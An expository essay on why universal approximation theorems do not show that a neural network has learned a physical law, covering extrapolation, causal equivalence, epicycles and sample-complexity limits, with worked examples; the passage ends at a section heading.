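# Why Universal Approximation Does Not Show That a Neural Network Has Learned the Physics

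## From a good fit to a claim about physics

The universal approximation theorems concern artificial neural networks, the adjustable functions used in most present-day machine learning. They show that for any continuous function on a compact set, and any chosen error, some network of a given kind approximates the function to within that error. (In ordinary space, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges, such as all temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees.) Physicists and engineers use networks to predict orbits, weather and the flow of fluids, and they often cite the theorems to explain why the method can work. Some people go further and conclude that a network which predicts a physical system well has learned the law or mechanism behind it. That may be true of a particular network, but the theorems do not support the conclusion, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

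### Networks and training

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and an adjustable bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. A neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the bias, and σ is the activation function. A common σ leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer. Without the nonlinear step, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

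Training is the search for good weights and biases. It needs examples, each an input paired with the right output, and a loss function, which combines the network's errors on those examples into one number (often the average squared error). An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The training range is the region of inputs that the examples came from, and extrapolation is prediction outside that range.

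The user of a network does not fix the form of the function in advance. The form emerges from the data, as the review *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026) points out. This is convenient when nobody knows the right formula, but it also means that the result is a long table of weights rather than a short formula someone can read.

Neural networks are used to model physical systems in several ways. An engineer may run a slow simulation a few hundred times and train a network on the results as a fast substitute. A forecaster may train a network on past records to predict tomorrow's state of the atmosphere from today's. A physicist who wants to solve a known differential equation can train a physics-informed neural network (PINN), whose loss function penalises violations of the equation and mismatches with boundary conditions or data. This work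 is commonly called scientific machine learning, and *AdS/Deep-Learning made easy II* (2025) describes its central aim as combining established scientific principles with modern learning methods. Because the physicist supplies the law in a PINN, the question of whether a network has *found* a law applies mostly to networks that learn from data alone.

Introductions to these methods tend to cite the universal approximation theorem early. *Facets of Gravity* (2026), a text on spacetime physics, presents neural networks as universal function approximators, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the theorem as part of the reason they are useful in many sciences. That much is fair, because a tool that couldn't represent the answer would be useless, and the theorem removes that worry.

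### An inference with four gaps

The argument from approximation to physics, written out, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law that governs the system is a continuous function from conditions to outcomes.
2. Some neural network approximates any such function as closely as anyone likes.
3. This trained network fits the data closely.
4. So this network has learned the law.

People do make arguments like this. *The Extrapolation Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the neural networks of the day could not extrapolate, however much data they got. A commenter objected that networks are universal function approximators, so a large enough one with the right weights can approximate the extrapolating function. The commenter admitted that no algorithm is guaranteed to find those weights, and that the objection was "pretty much assuming away the entire problem".

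One reader replied that a universal approximation theorem has to hold for all functions, while extrapolation means guessing a specific one, so no theorem of this kind could show that a network extrapolates. Another, who said they were a machine-learning professor, added that the theorem assumes a bounded domain. The commenter they were answering then made a different argument, that networks can learn good expectations about a whole domain from large amounts of earlier data. This argument is much better and may well be right for many tasks, but it depends on data and training, not on universal approximation.

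The worry dates back to at least the early 1990s. In a Usenet post titled *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Choy (1993) asked how anyone could be sure that a network taught y = cos x between −π and π would still give cos x outside that range.

The first premise needs narrowing because some physical relationships are not continuous everywhere. In a shock wave, such as the one ahead of a supersonic aircraft, the pressure changes across a layer so thin that the usual equations for a gas without viscosity treat the change as a jump. If a quantity jumps by an amount J, any continuous function, including a network with continuous activation functions, has a worst-case error of at least J/2 near the jump. Extra neurons can shrink the average error but cannot bring the worst-case error below J/2. In Newton's inverse-square law, the force grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so the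 law is continuous only on ranges that keep the bodies apart.

Even where the premise holds, the conclusion does not follow, because the theorem is an existence result. It guarantees that a suitable network exists, not that the laboratory's network is one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, list this first among the theorem's restrictions, noting that it gives no assurance that training on finite data will find the right weights. They use the point to argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but it does not support that much larger thesis, because the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of failure. Training very often finds good weights, and a low error on fresh test data shows that it has, at least for inputs like those in the test.

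The theorem bounds the error only on a compact set, so a good fit over the training range does not show that a network is accurate outside it. For example, two networks can agree to six decimal places at every temperature from 0 to 100 degrees and differ greatly at 150.

A function that fits the data may also not be the only one that does. Suppose a law f passes exactly through measurements at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Then f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) passes through them too, for every value of c. Since the data can't distinguish between these functions, which one a method produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to produce some functions rather than others that fit equally well. Universality, if anything, makes this problem worse, because a family of networks that can match any function can also match every wrong function that fits the data.

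The last step, inferring the same mechanism from the same function, can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an algebraic example, shown here with numbers. In one system, Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V are outside disturbances. In another, Y is as before but Z = 7X + W, where W equals 3U + V. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that both systems produce the same values of X, Y and Z. They are observationally equivalent, meaning that the available data cannot distinguish them. Now suppose an intervention, a deliberate change to one quantity, raises Y by one unit without directly changing anything else. Z rises by three in the first system but does not change in the second.

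Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, proved a general result of this sort for structural causal models, in which each variable is fixed by its own function of other variables and outside influences. They stated and disproved the claim that networks able to approximate any function can learn any such system from its data. For every structural causal model, there is a model built out of networks that matches it completely, both in what an observer would see and in what interventions would do. But for all except a set of measure zero, there is also a network model that matches all the observations and gets interventions wrong. Their proof covers variables with finitely many values. The remedy they describe is to supply a diagram of which variables influence which, knowledge that a larger network cannot replace, but even then only some effects become computable.

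### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science studied this problem well before anyone raised it about neural networks. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, used the example of a barometer. Changes in air pressure cause both storms and barometer readings, so the readings predict storms. But if someone randomly sets the dial high or low and nails it in place, the readings no longer have anything to do with the weather. A network trained on years of readings would forecast storms well but fail on the nailed dial. Because the inputs would all still lie inside its training range, extrapolation would not explain the failure.

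According to Woodward, a relationship explains something if it is invariant under at least some interventions. This means that it still holds when something changes one of its variables and affects the outcome only through that variable. The inverse-square law meets this condition because it gives the new force when the masses or the distance change. Together with the laws of motion, it also gives the conditions under which a body would follow an ellipse or spiral in.

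Invariance comes in degrees, which matters for networks. Woodward borrows an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, in which somebody measures a car's top speed against the position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and it even holds under some interventions, since pressing the pedal does change the speed. But it will no longer hold on a hill, in a headwind or after the spark plugs are cleaned, and in Haavelmo's words it leaves "the whole inner mechanism of a car in complete mystery".

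*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change from start to finish. For example, one neuron releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the next neuron responds. The paper calls a description purely in terms of inputs, outputs and changes of state "artificial and impoverished" because it leaves out the entities and activities that produce the change.

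Machamer and colleagues confined their account to neurobiology and molecular biology, and it is not obvious how to apply it to gravity. In Newton's theory, nothing travels from the Sun to the planet, so there is no intermediate stage to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a force acting at a distance would count as causal for an interventionist, but not for philosophers who require a continuous process that carries energy or momentum. A less demanding definition is enough for physics: a mechanism is the quantities and dependencies that produce a system's behaviour and determine how that behaviour would change if someone altered one of them. Most of this definition comes from Woodward, but Machamer and colleagues add a reason to examine what happens between input and output.

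"Learning the physics" can then mean at least four different things. For a network that predicts the path of a planet, they are:

1. **Right outputs in the training range.** The network gives the planet's position under conditions like those in its data.
2. **Right outputs wherever the law holds.** It also gives correct positions centuries ahead, and for orbits of sizes and shapes that it never met in training.
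3. **Right responses when a mass or force is changed.** Make the star twice as heavy, and the prediction changes as the real path would.
4. **Internal quantities that do the work of the law's quantities.** Somewhere in the computation a quantity plays the part of force or energy, so that altering it inside the network alters the predicted path in the corresponding way.

These get roughly more demanding, but they are not strictly ordered. A network whose only input is the date can't be asked about a heavier star, because it has no input for the star's mass. A network trained on simulations with many different masses might respond correctly to each of them and still contain nothing that resembles a force. Woodward would probably accept the second network, while Machamer and colleagues would want to examine its internal workings. Finding no force there would not show that the network had failed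 to learn the physics, because physicists can do all of mechanics in terms of energies instead.

*Discovering Scaling Exponents with Physics-Informed Müntz-Szász Networks* (2026) describes a case where a network's outputs are right but don't directly give the quantity that matters. Near a sharp corner in a material or a container, the solution of a differential equation often varies as some power of the distance to the corner, and theory predicts the exponent. A PINN can learn the solution accurately there, with a residual (the amount by which a candidate solution fails to satisfy the equation at a point) that goes to zero. But the exponent is only implicit in the weights, so the physicist has to fit a second formula to the network's output to get it, which introduces further errors.

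### Two circles and an offset

Astronomy has an example of the whole problem that needs no network at all. Until Kepler, astronomers described the planets with circles upon circles: the planet rides on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre rides on a larger one, the deferent. To see how well this works, put the Sun at zero and write the planet's position as a complex number z. Let a be half the long axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity, which is zero for a circle. Let M be an angle that grows steadily with time, starts at zero when the planet is nearest the Sun, and goes round once per orbit. For small e,

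z/a = exp(iM) + (e/2) exp(2iM) − 3e/2,

up to terms of order e². The first term is a point moving steadily round a circle of radius 1. The next is a small circle of radius e/2 that turns twice as fast, and the last shifts the whole figure sideways. At M = 0 the distance from the Sun comes out as 1 − e and half an orbit later as 1 + e, which are exactly the ellipse's nearest and farthest points in units of a.

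Copernicus used this arrangement, and Sugon, Bragais and McNamara (2008), in *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory*, derived it from Newton's law. (They count time from the farthest point, which reverses the signs of the small circle and the offset.) They started from a circular orbit, added a small disturbance and kept only the first-order terms. Newton's law then allows only two circles and an offset, and requires the offset to be three times the radius of the small circle. To the same accuracy, the planet also sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is Kepler's second law. So the formula reflects some of the physics. But the derivation starts from the force, and someone who had only the circles could not infer the force from them without further assumptions.

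Seen from the Sun, the fit's error in the planet's direction is about (e²/4) sin 2M. For the Earth, with e = 0.0167, that is at most 14 arcseconds, far below what the naked eye can detect. *Astronomia Ova* (Moore, Smith and Mertens, 2026) gives the eccentricity of Mars as 0.09, which makes the error about seven arcminutes, a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Tycho Brahe's observations were good enough to show it. Ptolemy's equant, a point from which the planet's motion looks uniform, has the same leading error, and Moore and colleagues suggest that without Mars, Kepler might have had no scientific grounds for rejecting the equant. Whether astronomers could use the data to tell a wrong model from a right one depended on which planets happened to be easy to see.

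A combination of circles can closely fit even the orbit of Mars. The error drops to order e³ if the main circle shrinks by e²/2 and two circles are added, one of radius 3e²/8 that turns three times as fast as the main one and another of radius e²/8 that turns backwards. Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, showed that describing such motions by epicycles is completely equivalent to writing them as Fourier series, which are sums of steady oscillations. More terms bring such a sum closer to the motion, so adding circles improves the fit to an orbit just as adding neurons improves a network's fit. According to *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025), Earth-centred calculations, which used this approach, agreed with ancient measurements far better than the Sun-centred theory of Aristarchus did.

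Because a planet's motion repeats, a good set of circles also extrapolates well for many orbits past the observations it was fitted to, even though it includes no mechanism for the motion.

The sum of circles has no term for force or mass. Suppose the Sun instantly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly escape speed, and it would leave along a parabola and never return. The sum of circles would still predict its return the next year. Gallavotti observes that Greek astronomers, who depended entirely on the motions they could see, had no way to study planets on orbits of other sizes, whereas after Newton it became routine to imagine Jupiter at twice its actual distance. Newton's theory makes this possible because it links the size of an orbit to its period, which in the sum of circles are separate numbers, each fitted to the observations.

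### Newton's law has a limited range too

A defender of networks can object that this standard is unfair because it would seem to rule out Newton's law as well, which also has a limited range. Newton's law fails near black holes and at speeds close to that of light, and even Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts.

According to Woodward, every explanatory relationship has a domain of invariance, the range of changes over which it continues to hold. The domain of Newton's law lies wholly inside the larger domain of general relativity, just as the domain of the ideal gas law lies inside that of van der Waals's more detailed equation. A claim about a mechanism always applies to some domain, such as particular masses and distances, and speeds well below that of light. Within its domain, Newton's law correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody has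 ever made. The circles were flawed because they can't predict how a change in the Sun's mass would affect even the planet they fit, not because their range was limited.

The two kinds of limit also have different origins. Newton's law becomes inaccurate when gravity is strong enough or things move fast enough, for reasons general relativity explains, whereas a training range ends wherever somebody stopped collecting data. A network doesn't have to be right about black holes to be credited with learning Newtonian gravity. A reasonable test is to specify the masses, distances and speeds for which it is supposed to have learned the law, change one of them within those limits, and compare the network's prediction with the law's.

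## What the universal approximation theorems prove

The best-known universal approximation theorem is about networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of neurons between the inputs and the output. Such a network computes

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is a list of d input numbers, w₁·x is the first neuron's weighted sum of them, a₁ is the weight on that neuron's output, and N is the number of neurons. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, assume that the activation function σ is continuous apart from finitely many breaks and stays bounded on any bounded interval. The following is then true if and only if σ is not a polynomial:

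*For every continuous function f of d inputs, every compact set K and every error ε > 0, there is a network g of this form with |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in K.*

George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for sigmoid activation functions, S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar result the same year, and in 1993 Moshe Leshno and three colleagues found the exact condition on σ. Polynomials have to be excluded because if σ is a cubic, for example, any sum of neurons is a polynomial of degree at most three, however many neurons there are. All the activation functions in common use meet the condition.

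Once the target f, the set K and the error ε are fixed, the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists. The choice of weights can therefore rely on complete knowledge of f, the network can be different for each f, K and ε, and N can be as large as necessary. The theorem does not involve data. Someone who trains a network has to choose a method and work from a finite number of measurements without knowing f.

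### Building a network from steps

The proof for one input is simple. If k is large, the sigmoid neuron σ(k(x − t)) is roughly a step at t, close to 0 to the left and close to 1 to the right. Subtracting a step at t + h from a step at t leaves a bump that is about 1 between the two points and about 0 elsewhere. To approximate f on an interval, we can divide the interval into pieces of width h, multiply a bump on each piece by the value of f at the middle of that piece, and add the results. Where two bumps meet, the sum lies between the values of f at the middles of the two pieces.

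This works because a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is uniformly continuous, which means that for any chosen amount, there is a single width h small enough to keep f from changing by more than that amount across neighbouring pieces anywhere in the interval. There may be no such h on the whole number line, where x², for example, gets steeper without limit.

With several inputs, a neuron has the same output all along any line or plane on which its weighted sum is constant, so a difference of two neurons makes a long ridge instead of a bump. Petersen and Zech solve this by splitting polynomials into terms that each depend on only one weighted sum of the inputs. For example, xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, where one square depends only on x + y and the other only on x − y. The one-input result gives neurons that approximate each square, and together these neurons form a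 one-hidden-layer network that approximates xy. Every polynomial can be split this way, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

One proof for smooth activation functions constructs networks that rely on huge terms cancelling almost perfectly. When h is small, (σ(hx + b) − σ(b))/h is close to a constant times x, so two nearly identical neurons can approximate a straight line. Taking further differences gives x², x³ and so on, but each step divides by h again. With h = 0.001, the output weights for x³ are around a billion. The theorem does not require training to find such a network, and nobody would expect it to.

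A more practical construction uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), the activation function that sets negative totals to zero. With one input, each ReLU neuron adds one bend, so the network's graph is a chain of straight pieces. Suppose each piece has width h and meets f at both ends. If f has a continuous second derivative f″, the absolute error at a point x in the piece from s to s + h is |f″(ξ)|(x − s)(s + h − x)/2 for some ξ in that piece. The product (x − s)(s + h − x) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so the error is never more than h² max|f″|/8. Halving the width of the pieces cuts this bound to a quarter.

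The inverse-square law, f(r) = 1/r², has second derivative 6/r⁴. For distances from 1 to 10, this is largest at r = 1, so straight pieces of width h approximate the law with an error of at most 0.75h². An error of one millionth requires pieces about 0.00115 wide, or about 7,800 of them. If the pieces can be longer where the curve is flatter, about 780 are enough. The network then matches the law to within a millionth throughout the range, but it consists of a list of bends and slopes in which the exponent 2 does not appear.

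The number of boxes grows steeply with the number of inputs. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives a million boxes for six inputs, such as the positions of two bodies, and a trillion for twelve, if the velocities are included. These counts apply to a simple grid. A better network may need far fewer neurons, but the theorem gives no upper limit on how many are needed.

### Polynomials and tables are universal too

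Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. Sums of sines and cosines can do the same on any interval shorter than their common period, which is why adding epicycles could always improve the fit to an orbit. A lookup table is also universal if the user draws straight lines between its entries. Such a table, listing 1/r² at the ends of those 7,800 pieces, gives exactly the same outputs as the ReLU network, but no one would say that the table had discovered Newton's law.

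Universality is a property of the whole family of networks before any of them has been trained, and tables and polynomials have it too. It would be evidence of physical insight only if it were more common among methods that find mechanisms than among methods that don't.

Petersen and Zech also describe an extreme case in which a single neuron is universal. There are only countably many polynomials with rational coefficients, so they can be numbered. An activation function σ can then be built whose graph between 2i and 2i + 1 is a copy of polynomial number i between 0 and 1, with straight lines joining the copies. For inputs x between 0 and 1, σ(x + 2i) is exactly polynomial number i, so a neuron with weight 1 and the right bias can approximate any continuous function there as closely as desired. The bias only selects a polynomial from the list, and it may need an enormous number of digits.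 A small number of weights therefore does not by itself show that a network has found something simple.

*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a forum post on learning theory, accepts that universality doesn't distinguish networks from polynomials or lookup tables, and looks for the difference in efficiency. It mainly suggests that deep networks, which have many layers, suit functions built up step by step from smaller ones. A sawtooth is the standard example. Two ReLU neurons can make a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and comes back down. Feeding its output into a second tent gives two tents side by side, and each further layer doubles the number. Twenty layers, with forty neurons in all, produce 1,048,576 straight pieces, while a network with one hidden layer would need about a million neurons to produce as many.

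Many physical systems have this kind of structure. The force on one of ten gravitating bodies is the sum of nine pairwise forces, so a network that reuses one small component for every pair has a much simpler function to learn than one that treats all thirty coordinates as a single unstructured input. This is a good argument for using deep networks in physics, and probably part of why they work. But the argument depends on particular properties of the target function, whereas the universal approximation theorem applies to every continuous function.

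### Slopes and whole functions

A network can closely match a function's values but get its slope badly wrong. Adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. In mechanics, force is minus the slope of potential energy, so a network that fits the energy closely might still give useless forces.

Some versions of the theorem also cover derivatives. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) includes a proof for functions with continuous first derivatives on a bounded region with a reasonably regular edge. Some one-hidden-layer ReLU network comes as close as desired to both the function and its first derivatives, except exactly at the bends, where the network has no slope. But matching the slopes takes a larger network than matching the values to the same accuracy. With straight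 pieces of width h, the slope can be off by as much as h max|f″|/2. For the inverse-square network with equal pieces, this bound is about 0.0035, thousands of times larger than the error in the values.

Physicists often want to predict a whole function from another one, such as the temperature along a metal rod in an hour's time from the temperature along it now. A rule that turns functions into functions is called an operator. Tianping Chen and Hong Chen proved a universal approximation theorem for operators in 1995. Their network reads the input function u at fixed points and turns the readings into coefficients β₁(u), …, β_k(u). Another part of the network turns the place y where the user wants the answer into numbers τ₁(y), …, τ_k(y). The prediction at y is

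β₁(u)τ₁(y) + β₂(u)τ₂(y) + … + β_k(u)τ_k(y).

DeepONet, short for deep operator network, keeps this layout but uses a deep network for each part.

A set of functions can be bounded and include its edges without being compact. The ripples sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x, … all stay between −1 and 1, but a set that contains all of them is not compact, and no fixed set of reading points is fine enough for every one. The set of all temperature profiles between 0 and 100 degrees whose slope never exceeds 5 degrees per centimetre is compact. So the operator theorem assumes a limit on how rough the inputs can be.

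The operator must also be continuous, and operators that work backwards from effects to causes often are not. Heat flow, for example, smooths out fine ripples in temperature fastest. In suitable units, a ripple sin nx is multiplied by exp(−n²t) over time t, so for n = 10 and t = 0.1 a ripple of one degree shrinks to 0.00005 degrees. Working out the earlier temperatures from the later ones multiplies an error of that shape by 22,000, and errors with finer ripples by far more. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) proves that networks can solve such a problem to any desired precision only if it is conditionally well-posed. Roughly, this means that the answer depends continuously on the data once the possible answers are restricted to a suitable set. Choosing that set takes prior knowledge of what the answer could be.

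### Why the inputs must stay within limits

The theorems hold on any compact set, however large, but the network can depend on the set. One sigmoid network matches eˣ to within 0.01 from 0 to 10, and another does so from 0 to 1,000. No single sigmoid network does so for every x. Each sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so the network's output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of its output weights, whereas eˣ eventually exceeds any number.

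The function sin x never goes above 1, but it causes trouble too. Far enough to the right, every sigmoid neuron has levelled off, so the network's output approaches some constant c. The sine keeps returning to 1 and −1, and at least one of these is a distance of 1 or more from c. The worst error over all inputs is therefore at least 1, and a network that always outputs zero does just as well. (ReLU networks fail here as well, because they eventually continue in a straight line.)

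*Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) gives both examples and also notes an exception, which is that an activation function tailored to the target can succeed. One neuron with a sine activation function gives sin x exactly, but then the user has supplied the periodicity. According to van Nuland, the usual theorems do not rule out errors that grow exponentially or faster with the size of the input.

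The same paper contains an exact account of what is possible over all inputs. One hidden layer is enough for any continuous function that goes to zero in every direction. For bounded activation functions that level off at both ends, the full answer depends on whether the two ends have the same height:

- **Different heights, as with a sigmoid.** Networks with two or more hidden layers can approximate exactly the sums of products such as tanh(a₁·x) tanh(a₂·x), and the uniform limits of such sums. (The function tanh is a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1.)
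- **The same height, as with a bell curve.** Networks can approximate sums of functions that each depend on some linear combinations of the inputs and fade to zero as those combinations grow. Constants and uniform limits are also included.

Sigmoid networks with a single input can approximate a continuous function over the whole real line if and only if the function approaches a finite limit in each direction. For networks with bell-shaped activation functions, the two limits must also be equal.

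A sigmoid network can approximate the position of a damped pendulum for all future time because the pendulum comes to rest. No sigmoid network can do this for an undamped pendulum or a planet orbiting its star. The two pendulums obey almost the same equation, and the undamped pendulum's is simpler. In these examples, whether a network can approximate the motion forever depends on the motion's long-term behavior and hardly at all on how complicated the law is.

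### From existing to being learned

Let f be the law, g₁ the best network of some chosen size, g₂ the network of that size with the lowest loss on the data, and g₃ the network that training actually returns. Then

f − g₃ = (f − g₁) + (g₁ − g₂) + (g₂ − g₃).

The difference f − g₁ is the approximation error. The sampling error, g₁ − g₂, arises because the data cover only finitely many inputs. The optimisation error, g₂ − g₃, arises because training may not reach the lowest possible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes approximation theory as the study of "what can be represented before training is considered". A universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough network makes f − g₁ as small as desired, but it gives no information about the other two errors.

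Optimisation error can be large even when the approximation error is zero. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* describes fractal-like functions, closely related to the sawtooth, that deep networks can express efficiently but do not learn in practice. A typical ReLU network also has far fewer straight pieces than its layers allow.

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) examines how accurately an algorithm can recover a function from samples. It considers functions that ReLU networks approximate extremely well: for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights has an error of at most n^(−α). If α is 10, doubling the number of weights divides this bound by 1,024. The algorithm is given only the function's values at N points, which it may choose at random, and its running time is unlimited. If one sample per weight were enough,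 the error would also fall as N^(−α). Something very similar happens with polynomials and the smooth functions they approximate well. For networks, the worst-case error that any algorithm can guarantee falls no faster than N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs, however large α is.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner extended this result to errors measured by the p-norm. The p-norm is the p-th root of the absolute error raised to the power p and averaged over all points. It equals the mean absolute error for p = 1 and the root-mean-square error for p = 2, and it approaches the worst error as p goes to infinity. They proved that if a method guarantees an error that falls as N^(−β) for all these functions, then β is at most about 1/p + 1/d. For neural operators, including DeepONet, the limit is 1/p. The table gives the smallest increase in samples that could cut the guaranteed error to a hundredth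 under these limits, ignoring constant factors.

| Target and measure of error | Upper limit on β | Increase in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inputs, root-mean-square | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1,000 times |
| 100 inputs, root-mean-square | 1/2 + 1/100 = 0.51 | about 8,300 times |
| 6 inputs, worst case | 1/6 | a trillion times |
| Operator, root-mean-square | 1/2 | 10,000 times |
| Operator, worst case | 0 | more than any fixed power of 100 |

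By comparison, with α = 10 the *network* would need only about 1.6 times as many weights.

The proof uses a bump that the samples miss. Suppose an algorithm takes a million samples of a function of six inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Wherever the samples are placed, at least half of the points in the cube have an empty box around them, 0.05 wide in every direction. Two functions can then be zero everywhere except in one of these boxes, where one has a narrow bump pointing up and the other has the same bump pointing down. All million samples are zero for both functions, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both, and for at least one of them the error is at least as large as the bump. The bump fills a share of the cube proportional to 1/N, which produces the 1/p in the formula. The 1/d arises because a bump in this class of functions has to get lower as it gets narrower.

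Polynomials avoid the problem because the smooth functions they approximate well cannot contain bumps that are both narrow and tall. Networks can represent such bumps with few weights, and this flexibility causes the gap. Measuring slopes as well as values would not help, since the bump's slope is also zero everywhere outside its box. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether measurements that cover a whole region, such as averages, could do better. Their proof is for ReLU networks, and the question is still open for the smooth activation functions that are popular in operator learning.

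### Networks that no algorithm can compute

More data would not always be enough. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that for some well-conditioned problems, where small errors in the data do not grow out of control, a good network exists but no algorithm can compute it, even if it uses random choices. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which no algorithm can find a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half. For these problems, an algorithm can get K − 1 digits, but only with an unlimited supply of training data. K − 2 digits are possible from a small fixed number of samples.

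A small example illustrates how this can happen. The problem is to find, for a given y, the x₁ and x₂ that minimize |x₁| + |x₂| while satisfying a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = y. Medical scanners that take fewer measurements than the image has pixels lead to larger problems of this kind. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1. If a₁ is slightly larger, the answer is x₁ = y/a₁ and x₂ = 0, and if a₂ is slightly larger, it is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = y/a₂. A very simple network can compute either formula.

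The hard part is choosing between them, because an algorithm can read only finitely many digits of a₁ and a₂. If both numbers are exactly 1, the algorithm must stop reading at some point, say after 40 digits, and choose a network. It would choose the same network if a₁ alone were larger by one unit in the fiftieth digit, or if a₂ alone were. With y = 1, the right answers in those two cases are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network is wrong by about 0.7 or more in at least one of them.

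How much this matters in practice depends on K. If K is 10, the barrier is beyond the accuracy most engineers need, but if K is 3, a modest amount of data gives only one digit of accuracy. Colbrook and colleagues also found conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks, and designed such an algorithm.

Two related results are easy to misread. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a certain small network. This result concerns the network's weights, and it does not rule out good predictions, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that, for many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed layout gives results that are either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the input can change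 the answer. Networks that are both accurate and stable do exist for the same problems.

### Worst cases and real problems

These are worst-case results, and trained networks often do far better on practical problems. A guarantee for a whole class of functions has to cover the one with a bump hidden between the samples, while a real force law may have no such bump. Grohs and Voigtlaender's warning against deep learning where high accuracy is needed applies "if the only available information" is that networks approximate the function well. Stronger guarantees are possible with more information. For holomorphic operators, which are smooth enough to have convergent power series, researchers have proved that the error falls as a power of the number of samples.

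There is also direct evidence that training can find networks that theory proves exist. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) studies how to recover unknowns from noisy measurements when the answer may not depend continuously on the data. Taking enough measurements can turn such a problem into a stable one with finitely many unknowns, for which networks that resist noise provably exist. It was not clear in advance that ordinary training would find these networks, but in numerical experiments on many problems it produced networks as stable as the theory predicted.

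When a network does succeed from limited data, universality can't explain the success, because networks can approximate the functions with hidden bumps just as easily. The success has to come from some combination of the data, the inductive bias of the training method and the structure of the law.

In the inverse-square example, suppose that a physicist doesn't know the force law but has measured the force without error at 7,800 evenly spaced distances between 1 and 10. If the law's second derivative is never larger than 6 in magnitude, joining the points with straight lines gives a curve that agrees with the law to within about a millionth. Without that limit, the law could have a tall bump between two measurements, and the curve could be wrong there by any amount. No finite number of measurements can establish the limit, so the physicist has to get it from somewhere else, such as an accepted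 theory or experience with similar forces.

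## How networks behave outside their training range

A fitted curve stays close to the physical law between two measurements because the law can bend only so sharply. Beyond the last measurement, no further data constrain the curve. The network still produces an output there, which depends on its activation function, its architecture and the particular weights training produced. The physical law affects that output only through the data inside the training range.

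### A falling body that stops accelerating

If air resistance is negligible, a body dropped from rest falls s = 4.9t² metres in t seconds. Suppose somebody measures the fall from 0 to 1 second and fits it with ten straight pieces, each 0.1 seconds wide and meeting the curve at both ends. A ReLU network can do this with ten neurons:

g(t) = 0.49 ReLU(t) + 0.98 [ReLU(t − 0.1) + ReLU(t − 0.2) + … + ReLU(t − 0.9)].

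The second derivative of s is 9.8, so the error between 0 and 1 second is at most 0.1² × 9.8/8 = 0.01225 metres, or about 12 millimetres.

After 0.9 seconds all ten neurons are active. Each contributes a straight line, so their sum is a straight line from then on. It passes through 3.969 metres at 0.9 seconds and 4.9 metres at 1 second, so its slope is 9.31 metres per second. At 3 seconds the network predicts 4.9 + 2 × 9.31 = 23.5 metres, but the body has fallen 44.1 metres.

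The modelled body gains speed only in sudden jumps, 0.49 metres per second at the start and 0.98 at each bend. The last bend comes just before the end of the data, and from then on the body falls at a constant speed, without the acceleration gravity would cause.

Beyond 1 second, the error is 4.9(t − 1)(t − 0.9) metres, which is 10 centimetres at 1.1 seconds, 20.6 metres at 3 seconds and about 400 metres at 10 seconds. Using a thousand pieces instead of ten makes the error inside the training range ten thousand times smaller, but the error at 3 seconds only drops to 19.6 metres. It can't go any lower with pieces of this kind, because the slope of the last piece never exceeds the curve's slope at 1 second.

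### How soon the straight line begins

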